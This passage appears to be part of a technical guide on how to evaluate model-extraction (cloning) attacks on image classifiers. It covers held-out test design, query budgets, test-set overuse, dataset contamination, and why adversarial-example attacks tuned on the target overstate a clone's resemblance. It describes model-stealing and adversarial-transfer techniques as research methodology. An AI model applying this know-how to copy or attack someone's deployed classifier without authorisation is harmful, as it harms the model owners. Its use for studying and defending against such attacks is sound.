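The simplest test compares the clone and target on a random sample of the attacker's own inputs, held out from the clone's training. A clone that had only memorised the target's answers would do well on its training inputs and badly on these. The test can't detect failures on kinds of input that the attacker never collected. It also works poorly if the data contain near-copies, such as consecutive frames of a video. For video data, the experimenter should hold out whole videos rather than individual frames.

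A more demanding test uses inputs from a distribution that supplied none of the queries. Khaled and colleagues cloned a classifier of house numbers photographed from the street, using ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels as queries. On held-out house numbers, the clone agreed with the target 57.50% of the time after 15,000 queries and 84.84% after 50,000. This is good evidence of copying, because ImageNet's labels don't name digits and the clone had to learn them from the target's answers. A low score would have been harder to interpret, since clones from repeated runs of the same attack also agree less with each other off the test distribution. A high score shows agreement only on the distribution tested.

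An experimenter can also hold out a class, for example by having the attacker send a traffic-sign classifier no stop signs and then testing the clone on them. If the target returns probabilities, the clone may have learned something about stop signs from the small probabilities the target assigned to "stop" when shown other red signs. If the target returns only labels, the clone's training data may not include the label "stop" at all, so the clone could score near zero on stop signs however well it copied everything else. For a model that does several jobs, the experimenter can hold out a whole task instead.

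Sometimes an attacker wants to copy only some of the target's classes. In their review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment by Okada and colleagues in which such partial clones scored higher than clones of the full classifier for the same number of queries. The main test of a partial clone should use the classes it was meant to copy, since inputs from other classes show only where it stops resembling the target.

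To test the region near the decision boundary, the experimenter can take two pictures that the target labels differently, such as a cat and a dog, and query an even blend of them. If the target labels the blend "cat", its label must change somewhere between the blend and the dog, so the next query is the midpoint of those two. Ten queries locate a change of label to within about a thousandth of the distance between the pictures. The experimenter can then find where the clone's label changes between the same two pictures.

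The gap between those two points is more useful than an agreement rate, because very close to the border, a tiny shift in the border can reduce agreement to about half, even for an excellent clone. The gap matters to someone making adversarial examples, but it doesn't show how often ordinary inputs fall near the border. The experimenter should also start from new pictures, because some attacks deliberately place many of their training queries near the border.

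### The three-way split

Whatever the experimenter holds out, the attack needs inputs for training the clone, inputs for choosing its settings, and inputs for the final score. A clean procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a test distribution that suits the purpose of the clone. Draw the final test inputs from it and put them away.
2. Divide the attacker's own inputs at random into a training set and a validation set.
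3. Query the target on the training set and train several clones with different settings, such as the architecture or the learning rate.
4. Compare these clones on the validation set and keep the best one.
5. Fix the clone, its control and the rule for when two answers count as the same. Then open the final test inputs and score the clone once.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues used up to 45,000 pictures for training, 5,000 for validation and the 10,000 pictures in the standard CIFAR-10 test set for the final score.

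The validation set should be set aside before any queries are selected. Many attacks use active learning, which repeatedly picks the inputs that look most informative, often those closest to the clone's current decision boundary. The inputs left over are easier than average, so a validation set made from them would overstate how closely the clone matches the target.

Validation can also require queries to the target. An attacker who already has correct labels can calculate validation accuracy without the target, but validation fidelity requires the target's answers. The attacker pays for these answers like any others, and the target's owner can see them in the same logs. They also affect the result, because the attacker uses them to choose which clone to keep. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues therefore recommend including validation queries in the query budget, as Jindal and colleagues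 did.

Counting validation queries makes a large difference to small attacks. The budgets in *Attackers Can Do Better* range from 1,000 to 45,000 queries and cover only the training pictures. An attacker who chose settings by fidelity on the 5,000 validation pictures would need 6,000 queries for the smallest attack and 50,000 for the largest. The review cites a survey in which some deployed models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, or even fewer than 100.

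An attacker limited to 1,000 queries could use 800 for training and 200 for validation. But with 200 inputs and a fidelity near 80%, the standard error of the measured fidelity is about 2.8 percentage points, so the attacker couldn't reliably choose between settings whose fidelity differs by a point or two.

The target's answers on the final test don't count toward the attacker's query total if a researcher who controls the target collects them after the attack is over. If the attacker collects them to decide whether to continue the attack, they are validation answers and do count.

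### How a test set wears out

A test set gives a fair estimate of a clone's fidelity if it wasn't used to choose the clone. If the experimenter scores many clones on the same set and reports the best, that score will usually be partly due to luck. For example, among 100 clones that each have a true fidelity of 90%, the best score on 1,000 inputs would average about 92.4% if the clones' chance errors were independent. Clones of the same target often disagree with it on the same inputs, which reduces this effect. Mania and colleagues argue that similarity between models protects test sets from overuse in this way.

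The problem is worse when each result influences what the experimenter tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen at random from two classes, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data.

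Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined 500 of them in a vote. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout examples because, by luck, each chosen attribute leaned towards the correct label by about 0.015 standard deviations on those examples. Over 500 attributes this adds up to about 7.6, compared with a random spread of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$, and a vote with that much bias is right about 63% of the time. An attacker makes the same mistake by using one set of inputs to choose the queries, the architecture and when to stop training, and then reporting the clone's fidelity on that set.

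Dwork and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for reusing a test set. If a single use of the set gives a misleading result with probability at most $\beta$, then after the experimenter has received $k$ bits of information from it, the probability is at most $2^k\beta$. With 10,000 test inputs, the chance that one measurement is off by more than three percentage points is at most about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. After 20 yes-or-no answers, the bound is about 3%. After 25 it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. An exact score on 10,000 inputs carries up to about 13 bits, so two exact scores can also push the bound above 1. The actual error will usually be much smaller than this bound allows.

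Their remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a result from the training set, and the algorithm checks it against the holdout. If the two values are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise the algorithm returns the holdout value with random noise added, and the analyst uses up part of a fixed allowance. In the coin-toss experiment, this prevented the false 63%, though the reported accuracy could be off by up to four points. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar method for a wider range of hypotheses.

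Researchers who control the target can often collect a fresh test set without paying anyone to label it, because fidelity doesn't depend on correct labels. Collecting one is harder when the inputs are scarce, as with patient records or pictures of a rare class.

### The attacker's own score and the real one

A clean split can still give a wrong estimate if the validation inputs differ from those on which the clone will be used. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues cloned their most accurate CIFAR-10 target, the ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights. They trained ResNet-18 clones on pictures from either CINIC-10, a collection in the same ten classes, or the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attacker's validation pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, but the final test used CIFAR-10 pictures.

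| Attacker's pictures | Training queries | Validation fidelity | Test fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 1,000 | 95.50% | 67.10% |
| Artificial | 5,000 | 96.46% | 72.14% |
| Artificial | 20,000 | 97.10% | 69.16% |
| Artificial | 45,000 | 97.50% | 74.00% |
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 72.18% | 73.41% |
| CINIC-10 | 5,000 | 78.65% | 84.06% |
| CINIC-10 | 20,000 | 81.83% | 89.12% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 83.48% | 91.76% |

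At 45,000 queries, the attacker with artificial pictures would overestimate the clone's fidelity by 23.5 points, and the attacker with CINIC-10 would underestimate it by 8.3. An attacker who had both clones and only their validation scores would choose the one made with artificial pictures, although the CINIC-10 clone scores almost 18 points higher on the real test. Between 5,000 and 20,000 artificial pictures, validation fidelity also rose slightly while test fidelity fell by three points.

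Oliynyk and colleagues attribute the opposite errors to the complexity of the pictures. Clones do better on artificial pictures than on the real test because artificial pictures are simpler than CIFAR-10, and they do worse on CINIC-10 pictures because those are more complex.

"Simpler" here seems to mean easier for the clones to learn. After 1,000 queries with artificial pictures, all the clones were more than 93% accurate on the artificial validation set, while with 1,000 real CIFAR-10 pictures, no clone exceeded about 82%. The target did no better on the artificial pictures than on real ones, correctly classifying 96.78% of the artificial validation pictures and 97.14% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures.

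The way the researchers made the pictures may explain why. For several classes they used a single short description, such as "cat photo" or "deer photo". They also told the generator to avoid blurred backgrounds, cropped subjects and partial views. The prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so they listed about 30 kinds of bird instead. A clone can learn to match the target on such uniform pictures from a few examples and still fail to predict what the target does with a badly framed photograph.

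Validation pictures from the same source as the training pictures are familiar to the clone, which raises the validation score. They may also be easier or harder than the real test pictures, which can move the score either way. With artificial pictures, both effects raised the score. With CINIC-10, the difficulty of the pictures lowered the score more than their familiarity raised it. When the attacker used CIFAR-10 pictures for training and validation, the validation and test scores were very similar. An attacker with no real data can't tell from the validation score alone whether it is too high or too low.

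### Contamination

Overlap between datasets can bias even a well-chosen test. In the simplest case, the attacker has already used some of the final test inputs as queries, and the clone may remember the target's answers. If it remembers the answers for a share $q$ of the test inputs, and its fidelity on new inputs is $F$, the measured fidelity is $q + (1-q)F$. For example, if $F$ is 80% and the clone remembers the answers for a tenth of the test inputs, the measured fidelity is 82%.

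The target makes few mistakes on pictures it was trained on, so including them in the test adds few errors for the clone to reproduce. An attacker who uses these pictures as queries also has better data than most outsiders would.

Overlap between the attacker's data and the target's can be hard to notice. CINIC-10, for instance, combines CIFAR-10 pictures with shrunken ImageNet ones, so an attacker who queries with it may send a CIFAR-10 target its own training pictures unless the experimenter removes them. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend checking the attacker's data against the target's training and test data, and say that removing shared items can bring an experiment closer to the attack it is meant to study. Searching for identical files isn't enough, because resizing or cropping can disguise a copy. The experimenter should remove shared items from the attacker's data,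 since Oliynyk and colleagues also advise leaving standard test sets unmodified so that results remain comparable.

The effect of pretraining is harder to remove. A clone that starts from ImageNet weights has learned from many pictures of animals and vehicles before its first query. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a ResNet-18 clone with ImageNet weights reached 81.31% fidelity to SimpleNet after 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, while a SimpleNet clone that started from random weights reached 50.39% after the same number. Some of the difference may be due to architecture, but much of the ResNet-18 clone's early fidelity probably came from ImageNet pretraining. A control with the same starting weights would show how much.

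The queries may also come from the target's pretraining data. Khaled and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 and house-number targets from ImageNet weights, then queried them with ImageNet pictures. This doesn't contaminate the final test on house numbers, but the target may respond differently to pictures from its pretraining data than to unfamiliar ones. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about an attacker whose pictures were not in that data.

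Artificial images have the same problem, because the generator was trained on real ones. Researchers sometimes call an attack "data-free" even when its generator was trained on a great deal of data. Few papers give enough detail to judge any of this. Of the 47 in the review, only 7 report whether the target started from pretrained weights, and 18 report whether the clone did.

### Two clones that pass the wrong test

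Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has 50 classes, one of which makes up 0.2% of ordinary inputs. A clone agrees with it on every input except those in the rare class, which the clone always gets wrong. The clone isn't functionally equivalent to its target, but its fidelity on ordinary inputs is 99.8%, and its accuracy is at most 0.2 percentage points below the target's. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary inputs has about a one in seven chance of containing none from the rare class, in which case the measured fidelity would be 100%.

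Averaging over classes makes the failure easier to see:

$$F_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} \Pr\left[\hat g(x) = c \mid \hat f(x) = c\right]$$

Each term is the share of inputs with target label $c$ on which the clone gives the same label, so every class counts equally. Here the average is 98%, and agreement on the rare class is 0%. To measure agreement on the rare class properly, the experimenter has to collect extra examples of it, since 10,000 ordinary inputs would contain only about 20. This works only for classes the experimenter knows to check, so it wouldn't find the tiny, arbitrary regions of disagreement that Jagielski and colleagues built into their worst-case networks.

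The second clone agrees with its target only on the distribution its training queries came from. The clone trained on artificial pictures is a mild example. Its fidelity is 97.50% on artificial pictures and 74.00% on real photographs, and each figure is correct for its distribution. Testing only on held-out artificial pictures would miss the problem, because they come from the same generator as the training pictures.

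The experimenter could check how much of even the 74% came from the target's answers by training a control model on the artificial pictures, using the labels that the prompts provide instead of the target's answers.

### Do only ordinary inputs matter?

Someone who wants a model to read digits will never ask it to classify random noise. It may therefore seem unreasonable to penalize a clone that agrees with its target on all ordinary inputs but disagrees on strange ones.

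A thief should mostly test the clone on the inputs it will receive, in their usual proportions. These may differ from the target's own test data. For example, someone who copies a chest X-ray classifier for use in another hospital needs images from that hospital's scanners. How much a rare class matters also depends on how harmful errors on it would be. A thief who copies a traffic sign classifier could ignore errors on an unusual parking sign, but probably not on a level crossing warning.

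Jagielski and colleagues point out that natural data occupy a small part of the input space, which makes high fidelity on them much easier to achieve than functional equivalence. Adversarial examples lie just outside that part. If an attacker wants the clone for reconnaissance, to prepare such examples, the test should include natural inputs altered in the way the attacker intends to alter them.

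Khaled and colleagues tested their models on adversarial examples separately from ordinary pictures. Some of the targets had been trained to resist adversarial examples, and the clones of these targets were about as accurate on them as the targets were. But equal accuracy doesn't show that a clone and its target fail on the same examples, so a test on adversarial examples should also compare the two models' answers directly.

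For membership inference, Jagielski and colleagues recommend natural data, including any outliers. The final test needs both records that the target was trained on and records that it wasn't, marked accordingly. The training records would count as contamination in most other tests, and even here they must be new to the clone. The experimenter should compare the two models' probabilities as well as their predicted labels.

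## Why an attack tuned on the target says little about the clone

Attackers often make a clone to prepare adversarial examples, so it seems natural to judge the clone by how well those examples work. Suppose an attacker alters some pictures until the clone misclassifies them, then sends them to the target, which misclassifies most of them too. The attacker might reason as follows:

1. The attack came from the clone.
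2. The attack succeeds on the target.
3. Therefore the clone resembles the target.

An attack's success on the target shows that the clone resembles it only if nothing else could have made the attack succeed. But some success is likely without any copying, because adversarial examples often transfer even between models with different architectures and training sets, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes. The attacker may also have used the target's replies to improve the attack itself, as the spam attacker described earlier did.

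Tuning on the target means using the target's responses to choose or adjust any part of an attack after the clone has finished training. Using the target's responses isn't a fault in itself, since every clone depends on them. But responses used in training can help the attack only by changing what the clone learns, while responses used in tuning adjust the attack directly and can make it succeed without changing the clone.

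A successful attack is strong evidence that a clone is good only if success is much more likely with a good clone than with a poor one. Suppose untuned attacks succeed with 60% of good clones and 20% of poor ones. If a clone is initially as likely to be good as poor, a success raises the probability that it is good from 50% to 75%. If tuning the attacks on the target raised the success rates to 95% and 90%, a success would raise the probability from 50% to only about 51%.

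In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers whose parameters the attacker can't see. They distinguish attackers who can query the target before sending the final image from those who can't. Without queries, they attribute an attack's success to how similar the attacker's model is to the target, at least near the relevant decision boundaries, and how well the attack finds examples that work on more than one model. So even when an attack isn't tuned on the target, its success is partly due to the attack method.

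### How the target's replies enter the attack

The source model is the one on which an attacker prepares examples. It may be a clone, a control model or any classifier the attacker downloaded. Most of the experiments below used downloaded classifiers, so copying cannot explain any change in the attack's success rate in those experiments.

Attack methods have settings, such as the number of steps or the number of randomly altered copies of the picture used at each step. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) re-tested 23 attacks on ImageNet classifiers. With Inception-v3 as the source model and ResNet-50 as the target, an attack called DI fooled the target on 65.38% of pictures when it used one copy and 76.46% when it used 20. An attacker who tried both settings on the target would keep the better one and gain 11 percentage points, although the two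 models would be no more alike. The choice of method can matter even more. With the same unmodified ResNet-50 as the source, the weakest method fooled a DenseNet-121 target on 61.8% of pictures and the strongest on 99.0%.

The attacker must also decide when to stop altering a picture. Three of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested came close to their highest success rate on other models within ten steps, and further steps sometimes lowered it. The researchers call this overfitting because the alterations come to depend too much on the source model. An attacker who sees the target's replies can stop at the best point. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps, which shows how much the stopping point matters. But someone who picks the highest point on the plot has still tuned the attack on the target.

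An attacker can also prepare several altered versions of each picture and keep one that fools the target. If each version independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. This raises the success rate without improving the clone. Suya and colleagues call for better ways to pick the most promising version using only the attacker's own models.

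The attacker can choose the clone in the same way. Training usually leaves several saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the attacker can try examples from each on the target. Suya and colleagues describe attacks that use the target's replies to select the best source model from a set, or to decide how much weight to give each of several models. Zhao and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that this selects the clone most like the target. They modified a ResNet-50 source model in five ways that other researchers had proposed to improve transfer, then measured the resulting models against a DenseNet-121 target.

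| Source model | Target fooled | Source model's accuracy | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 100.0% | 14.8 |
| SGM | 90.3% | 100.0% | 14.8 |
| DSM | 95.7% | 97.6% | 15.9 |
| LinBP | 98.1% | 100.0% | 14.8 |
| RFA | 99.1% | 96.4% | 16.0 |
| IAA | 99.5% | 34.9% | 22.4 |

The last column shows how far each model's outputs were from the target's, with zero for identical outputs. The original model's accuracy is 100% because the researchers used only pictures that it and the other convolutional networks in the study classified correctly. An attacker who chose a source model by its attack success on the target would pick IAA, the least accurate of the six and the least similar to the target. Its inventors had adjusted its settings to make examples that transfer well. Ranking source models by attack success can put the least similar one first, though this might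 not hold among a clone's checkpoints, because these six models are versions of one network and none is a clone.

Finally, the attacker can change what counts as success. In a contest that Google Brain organised in 2017, Sangxia Huang worked on an attack meant to make classifiers give a particular wrong label (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). Adding random changes to the pictures during the attack made it much worse at this, although the classifiers usually gave some other wrong label. Huang kept the original criterion and removed the random changes. An attacker who switched to counting any wrong label after seeing the results could have reported the version with random changes as a success.

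### Inflated estimates

Choosing an attack by its results on the target can make the attack look better than it is. Suppose an attacker has 100 candidate attacks, each of which truly fools the target on 20% of pictures, and tries each of them on 50 pictures. One candidate has about a 1.4% chance of succeeding on 17 pictures or more. If the candidates' luck is independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

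$$1 - (1 - 0.0144)^{100} \approx 0.77$$

The best candidate will therefore typically show a success rate of about 34%, even though it is no better than the others.

This is the same error as picking the best of many clones on one test set, and it has the same remedy, which is to test the chosen attack on fresh pictures. Its success rate there would average 20%. Using more pictures for the selection also helps. With 5,000 pictures instead of 50, the best of the 100 attacks would score only about 21.4%.

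### Misattributed success

Testing on fresh pictures doesn't correct the other error, crediting the clone with success that came from the target's feedback. Suppose that 99 of the 100 candidates have a true success rate of 20% against the target and one has a rate of 60%. The attacker finds the strong candidate by trying them all on the target, and a test on 5,000 fresh pictures confirms the 60%. But the same clone also produced the 99 weak candidates. Without the target's replies, an attacker who picked one at random would have averaged 20.4%.

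The clone may be part of the reason the attack works, since it produced the strong candidate. But an unrelated classifier might also have produced one strong candidate in a hundred, and the same search would have found it. The attack works on fresh pictures, but to find out why, the experimenter has to repeat the search with a different source model.

Suya and colleagues found a similar problem in some studies that compared a new attack with an older one that had less information to use. They took an older attack that had lost such a comparison and gave it source models to use alongside its queries to the target, which overturned the published result. The older attack had lacked the newer one's advantage only because of how the researchers had set it up.

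An attack may also fail because the method is poor, which can make a close copy look like a bad one. In the 2017 competition, the team that won both attack tracks saw no transfer when it aimed for a particular wrong label. When any wrong label counted as success, the team's attack used many of the same source models and had the highest score in the contest.

### Separating the clone from the feedback

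To tell how much of an attack's success comes from the clone, an experimenter can run the attack from two source models, a clone and a control model. The experimenter runs each of them both with and without feedback from the target, which gives four arms:

1. Train the clone and the control in the same way on the same inputs.
2. In the two arms with feedback, choose the attack's settings, stopping point and checkpoint by its success on the target.
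3. In the two arms without feedback, search the same options by the same rule, but measure success on a validation ensemble, a group of other models that do the same task.
4. Freeze all four attacks and the rule for what counts as success.
5. Run each attack once on the same fresh pictures and record how often it fools the target.

The validation ensemble prevents an unfair comparison. If the experimenter used default settings in the arms without feedback, those attacks would do worse partly because nobody had tuned them. With the ensemble, every arm gets the same amount of tuning, and only the source of the replies differs. The ensemble should contain neither the target nor any clone of it.

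All four arms should have the same total number of queries, say 6,000. With feedback, the attacker spends 5,000 on training and 1,000 on tuning. Without feedback, all 6,000 go to training. The control gets its labels from elsewhere, but its training inputs still count as queries to the target. Otherwise, the attacker using the control would have 5,000 spare queries for tuning, which could hide a real advantage of the clone.

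This arrangement gives the clone an extra 1,000 training answers in the condition without feedback. To keep the clone exactly the same in both conditions, an experimenter can train it on 5,000 inputs each time and, in the condition without feedback, send the other 1,000 and discard the replies.

Here are some invented results:

| Source model | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 80% | 45% |
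| Control | 74% | 30% |

With feedback from the target, the clone reaches 80% and the control reaches 74%, so training on the target's answers accounts for only 6 points. Without the control, an attacker might conclude from the 80% that the clone was a close copy. When the attack gets no feedback, the clone's advantage over the control is 15 points. This larger gap is better evidence of resemblance, because the target's replies could help the attack only through the clone.

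The control without feedback succeeds on 30% of pictures, so the clone and feedback together add 50 points. There is no single correct way to divide those points between the two. Replacing the control with the clone first adds 15 points, and then allowing feedback adds 35. Allowing feedback first adds 44 points, and then switching to the clone adds 6. The clone's share of the gain is therefore 30% or 12%, depending on the order. The experimenter should report all four figures so that readers can make either comparison.

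The clone's advantage is smaller under feedback partly because success rates can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room for a gap. That doesn't fully explain this example, because the clone's odds of success also fall relative to the control's, from 1.9 times as high without feedback to 1.4 times as high with it. Feedback can also make the clone less useful by leading the attacker to weaknesses of the target that the clone would otherwise have revealed.

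If we treat the arms as independent, 1,000 test pictures would give a 95% margin of error of about 4 points for each of the clone's advantages and about 6 points for the difference between them. As with agreement rates, the experimenter also needs several clones and several controls.

Even the 15 points could partly come from something other than resemblance. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which source models trained on soft labels, which spread probability over several classes, produced adversarial examples that transferred better. DSM, one of the modified models in their test, is trained this way. A clone trained on the target's probabilities also learns from soft labels, so its examples might fool many models more often, including models it has never copied. The control described earlier, a clone trained on a second model's probabilities, would rule out this explanation.

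The experimenter can also vary the amount of feedback and plot the success rate of attacks from each source model against it. If the clone has learned something useful about the target, its attack should start ahead of the control's and need fewer replies to reach a given success rate. The control may eventually catch up, and in the invented example it nearly has after 1,000 replies.

### Using feedback without a source model

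A fifth arm uses feedback but no source model. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture, changes it, and keeps the changes that, judging by the target's replies, bring it closer to fooling the target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this attack fools the target on 55% of pictures after 1,000 replies. With the same feedback, attacks using the control reached 74% and attacks using the clone reached 80%. Using the clone therefore adds 25 points, of which 19 come from having any competent classifier and only 6 from copying the target.

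The experimenter should also run this arm with all 6,000 queries as feedback, because an attacker who doesn't train a clone can use them all this way. If the arm then reached 78%, training the clone would have gained the attacker only 2 points. This comparison shows whether cloning was worth the queries it used. The arm with 1,000 replies better shows what the source model contributes.

Attacks of this kind usually tune their changes to each picture separately, so the experimenter can't choose one set of changes in advance and apply it to new pictures. The experimenter has to fix the whole procedure before the final test, including how many replies it may use per picture, and count the replies used in that test as part of the budget. The same applies to any arm that uses feedback on individual pictures.

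Suya and colleagues describe several attacks that combine the two approaches. Some use a source model to find a better starting point, then continue with the target's replies. Others use the replies to retrain the source model, so it becomes more like the target as the attack proceeds. In the second case, the experimenter should save the clone before the attack begins and compare it with the final version. Otherwise, a good result could reflect resemblance that the clone gained during the attack.

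### Trying the target's adversarial examples on the clone

The experimenter can also test resemblance in the other direction, by using only the target to make adversarial examples and then trying them on the clone and the control. Someone with access to the target's parameters can use them to make the examples, while an outsider would have to rely on the target's replies. If the clone has learned the target's particular weaknesses, the examples should fool it more often than they fool the control.

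Tuning on the target does no harm in this reverse test. It makes the examples more effective against the target, but the test measures whether they also work on the clone. The experimenter must not tune them on the clone, however, since that would bring back the original problem with the two models exchanged.

Examples made on the clone show how many of its weaknesses the target shares, but measuring how many of the target's weaknesses the clone shares requires examples made on the target. If a clone's only weaknesses were a few it had learned from the target, its own examples would work well on the target, but most of the target's examples would fail on the clone. An attacker might be satisfied with such a clone, but it would be poor for studying how the target fails.

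Inaccurate models can also score well in the reverse test, because they get many pictures wrong anyway. The IAA source model misclassified about 65% of the unaltered pictures in Zhao and colleagues' test, so a raw count would show it as "fooled" by most of the target's examples even if the alterations had no effect on it. The experimenter should use only pictures that the target, the clone and the control all classify correctly when unaltered. It also helps to count how often each model gives the same wrong label as the target, because a fragile clone may misclassify almost any altered picture but is less likely to make the target's particular mistake.

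Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 pictures meet this condition. When the pictures are altered by an attack made on the target, the clone gives the target's wrong label on 210 of them (42%) and the control does so on 120 (24%). The 18-point difference is evidence that the clone learned something particular to the target, at least for pictures that are easy for all three models.

### Withheld pictures and withheld models

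The organisers of the 2017 competition gave the teams 1,000 pictures for development and kept another 5,000 secret, which they used to score 91 general attacks, 65 attacks aimed at a particular wrong label and 107 defences. None of the pictures had appeared in a public dataset. Teams therefore couldn't choose an attack by testing it on the pictures later used to score it, which would have inflated its final score.

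Keeping the pictures secret gave less protection against fitting an attack to particular models. Before the final round, the organisers held three optional development rounds, where they ran the submitted attacks against the submitted defences and calculated scores. Teams could then revise their entries, so those that took part had some feedback from defences they might face again.

The winning general attack used public classifiers as its source models, not clones of the defences, and still fooled the defences 78% of the time on average. A similar success rate from a clone would therefore need a control before it counted as evidence of resemblance. Success also varied widely between defences, falling to 14% against the most resistant one.

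Huang, whose attacks came second in both tracks, also withheld models. The general attack used seven classifiers as source models, and Huang chose its settings by trial and error on the development pictures. Huang then tested it on 18,000 ImageNet pictures, against both the source models and three classifiers not used to make the examples. The attack fooled one of the withheld models, Inception V4, on 91.69% of pictures. The other two had received adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data so that a model learns to resist them. The attack fooled these two on 62.76% and 58.11% of pictures, compared with 87.36% and 83.73% for the two source models with similar training.

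Reporting only the results on the source models would have greatly overstated how well the attack worked on new models that resist adversarial examples. The drop in success on the withheld models reflects more than tuning, because the attack used the source models' parameters directly and had only indirect influence on the others. The withheld models were also closely related to some of the source models, so success on an unfamiliar kind of classifier might be lower still.

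Another entrant, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, tested a defence with attacks made without using Inception V4. Examples made on Inception V3 alone fooled Inception V4 on 42.50% of pictures, those made on four adversarially trained classifiers on 21.88%, and those made on seven ordinary classifiers on 80.63%. An attacker with feedback from Inception V4 would quickly settle on the seven ordinary classifiers and report about 81%, without having copied Inception V4.

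A researcher who wants to judge a clone can keep the target out of the choice of attack. The researcher then uses the target only to train the clone, which has to learn from the target's answers, and to score the finished attack. The validation ensemble is used to choose the attack instead, as in the arms without feedback.

### What audits of transfer studies check

Several groups have re-tested published attacks and found earlier comparisons unreliable, mainly because of unequal settings, weak baselines or too narrow a range of models. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers had compared newer attacks that used several copies of each picture with older ones that used only one. One newer attack with 20 copies appeared to beat the older attack DI with one copy, by 68.62% to 65.38%. When both used 20 copies, DI won by nearly 8 points.

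Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred attacks in the same setting and found that some didn't beat established baselines. Of seven attacks that use several source models, five succeeded less often on average than a simple method that attacks four models together. Their list of neglected problems includes outdated model weights, saving pictures in unrealistic formats and ignoring how much computation attacks need. The list doesn't include choosing an attack's settings on the same models used for the final score.

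*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* reports a re-test of 12 attacks on 18 models of four types. Earlier studies had mostly used convolutional networks, which share some architectural biases. The wider test showed that those studies had often overestimated transfer, and it also changed the ranking of the attacks. Researchers who develop a method on one family of models may fit it to that family, even if they never adjust it for a particular target.

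In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) openly chose attack settings based on results on the test targets. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the target except its training data. They tried many combinations of attack techniques on ten classifiers, using each in turn as the source model and the others as targets. The best combination reduced the targets' average accuracy to 42.42%, and Li and colleagues suggest using it as a starting point for testing other methods. An attacker who knew only the target's training data couldn't have selected it this way.

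This hardly matters for Li and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare attack methods, not to find out whether any source model resembled a target. They used 5,000 pictures and many pairs of models, so luck probably had little effect on the winning score, and the next two combinations were within 0.04 points of it. But if someone used the winning combination to test a clone of one of those ten classifiers, the attack would already include information from the target. A control that used the same combination would have the same advantage, so comparing the clone with the control would still be useful.

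Tests on commercial services come closer to the condition without feedback, because searching for good settings there costs money. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested attacks on several such services without searching for the best settings on them, which would have cost too much. The paper limits its conclusions about the attacks to the settings it used. It kept one attack's setting at zero to make the comparison fair, but notes that a real attacker might prefer a higher value.

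### Risk and resemblance

Real attackers tune their attacks, which is a serious objection to judging attacks without feedback. An attacker who can query a classifier has no reason to ignore its replies, and the classifier's owner wants to know how often the attack will succeed with tuning included. Suya and colleagues make a similar argument about computing time. Researchers usually compare attacks after the same number of steps, but a practical attacker would choose whichever attack succeeds most often in the time available.

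Testing only frozen attacks could give the owner false confidence. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points to a related danger. A model that resists one transfer attack may not be robust, since the attack may have failed only because the source model was too different from it. In the invented example, an owner who saw only the 45% success rate would underestimate an attacker who could reach 80% with another thousand replies.

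The objection is right about measuring risk, and 80% is the figure that matters for an attacker with that budget. But that figure measures the risk from the clone and the feedback together, so the clone's advantage over the control without feedback is a better guide to resemblance. An attacker with a poor clone can still pose a high risk to the target, and one with an excellent clone may pose little risk if their method is weak.

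An owner who took the 80% success rate as proof of a close copy might spend most of the security budget on preventing cloning, which in this example is less useful than preventing tuning. If the owner prevented only cloning, the attacker would still have the control and its feedback, and success would fall to 74%. Preventing only tuning would reduce it to 45%.

Attacks without feedback are also a real threat. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker who can send something to a victim but never sees the classifier's response. Zhao and colleagues add that an attacker who doesn't probe the target with altered pictures is harder to detect. For the owner of a classifier that faces such attackers, the 45% measures risk as well as providing evidence about the clone.

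## Adversarial-example transfer as a measure of resemblance

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a transfer attack as one in which the attacker makes adversarial examples without querying the target. If an attacker makes examples this way on a clone and 70% of them fool the target, feedback from the target can't be the reason. The clone may resemble the target, or the examples may be able to fool almost any model for the same task.

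### Why transfer tests the decision boundary

A clone can have high fidelity on a test set even if its decision boundary differs from the target's, because few ordinary images lie close to either boundary. An adversarial example made on the clone has crossed the clone's boundary, so testing it on the target shows whether it has also crossed the target's.

In most picture files, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually limit how far an attack may change any one value. A limit of 4/255 allows a change of four levels. Suppose that altering a picture in a certain direction changes the clone's label after three levels and the target's after six. A fidelity test on the unaltered picture would miss this difference because the two models agree there. An attack limited to four levels would reveal it by fooling the clone but not the target. An attack limited to 16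 levels would probably fool both and hide the difference again.

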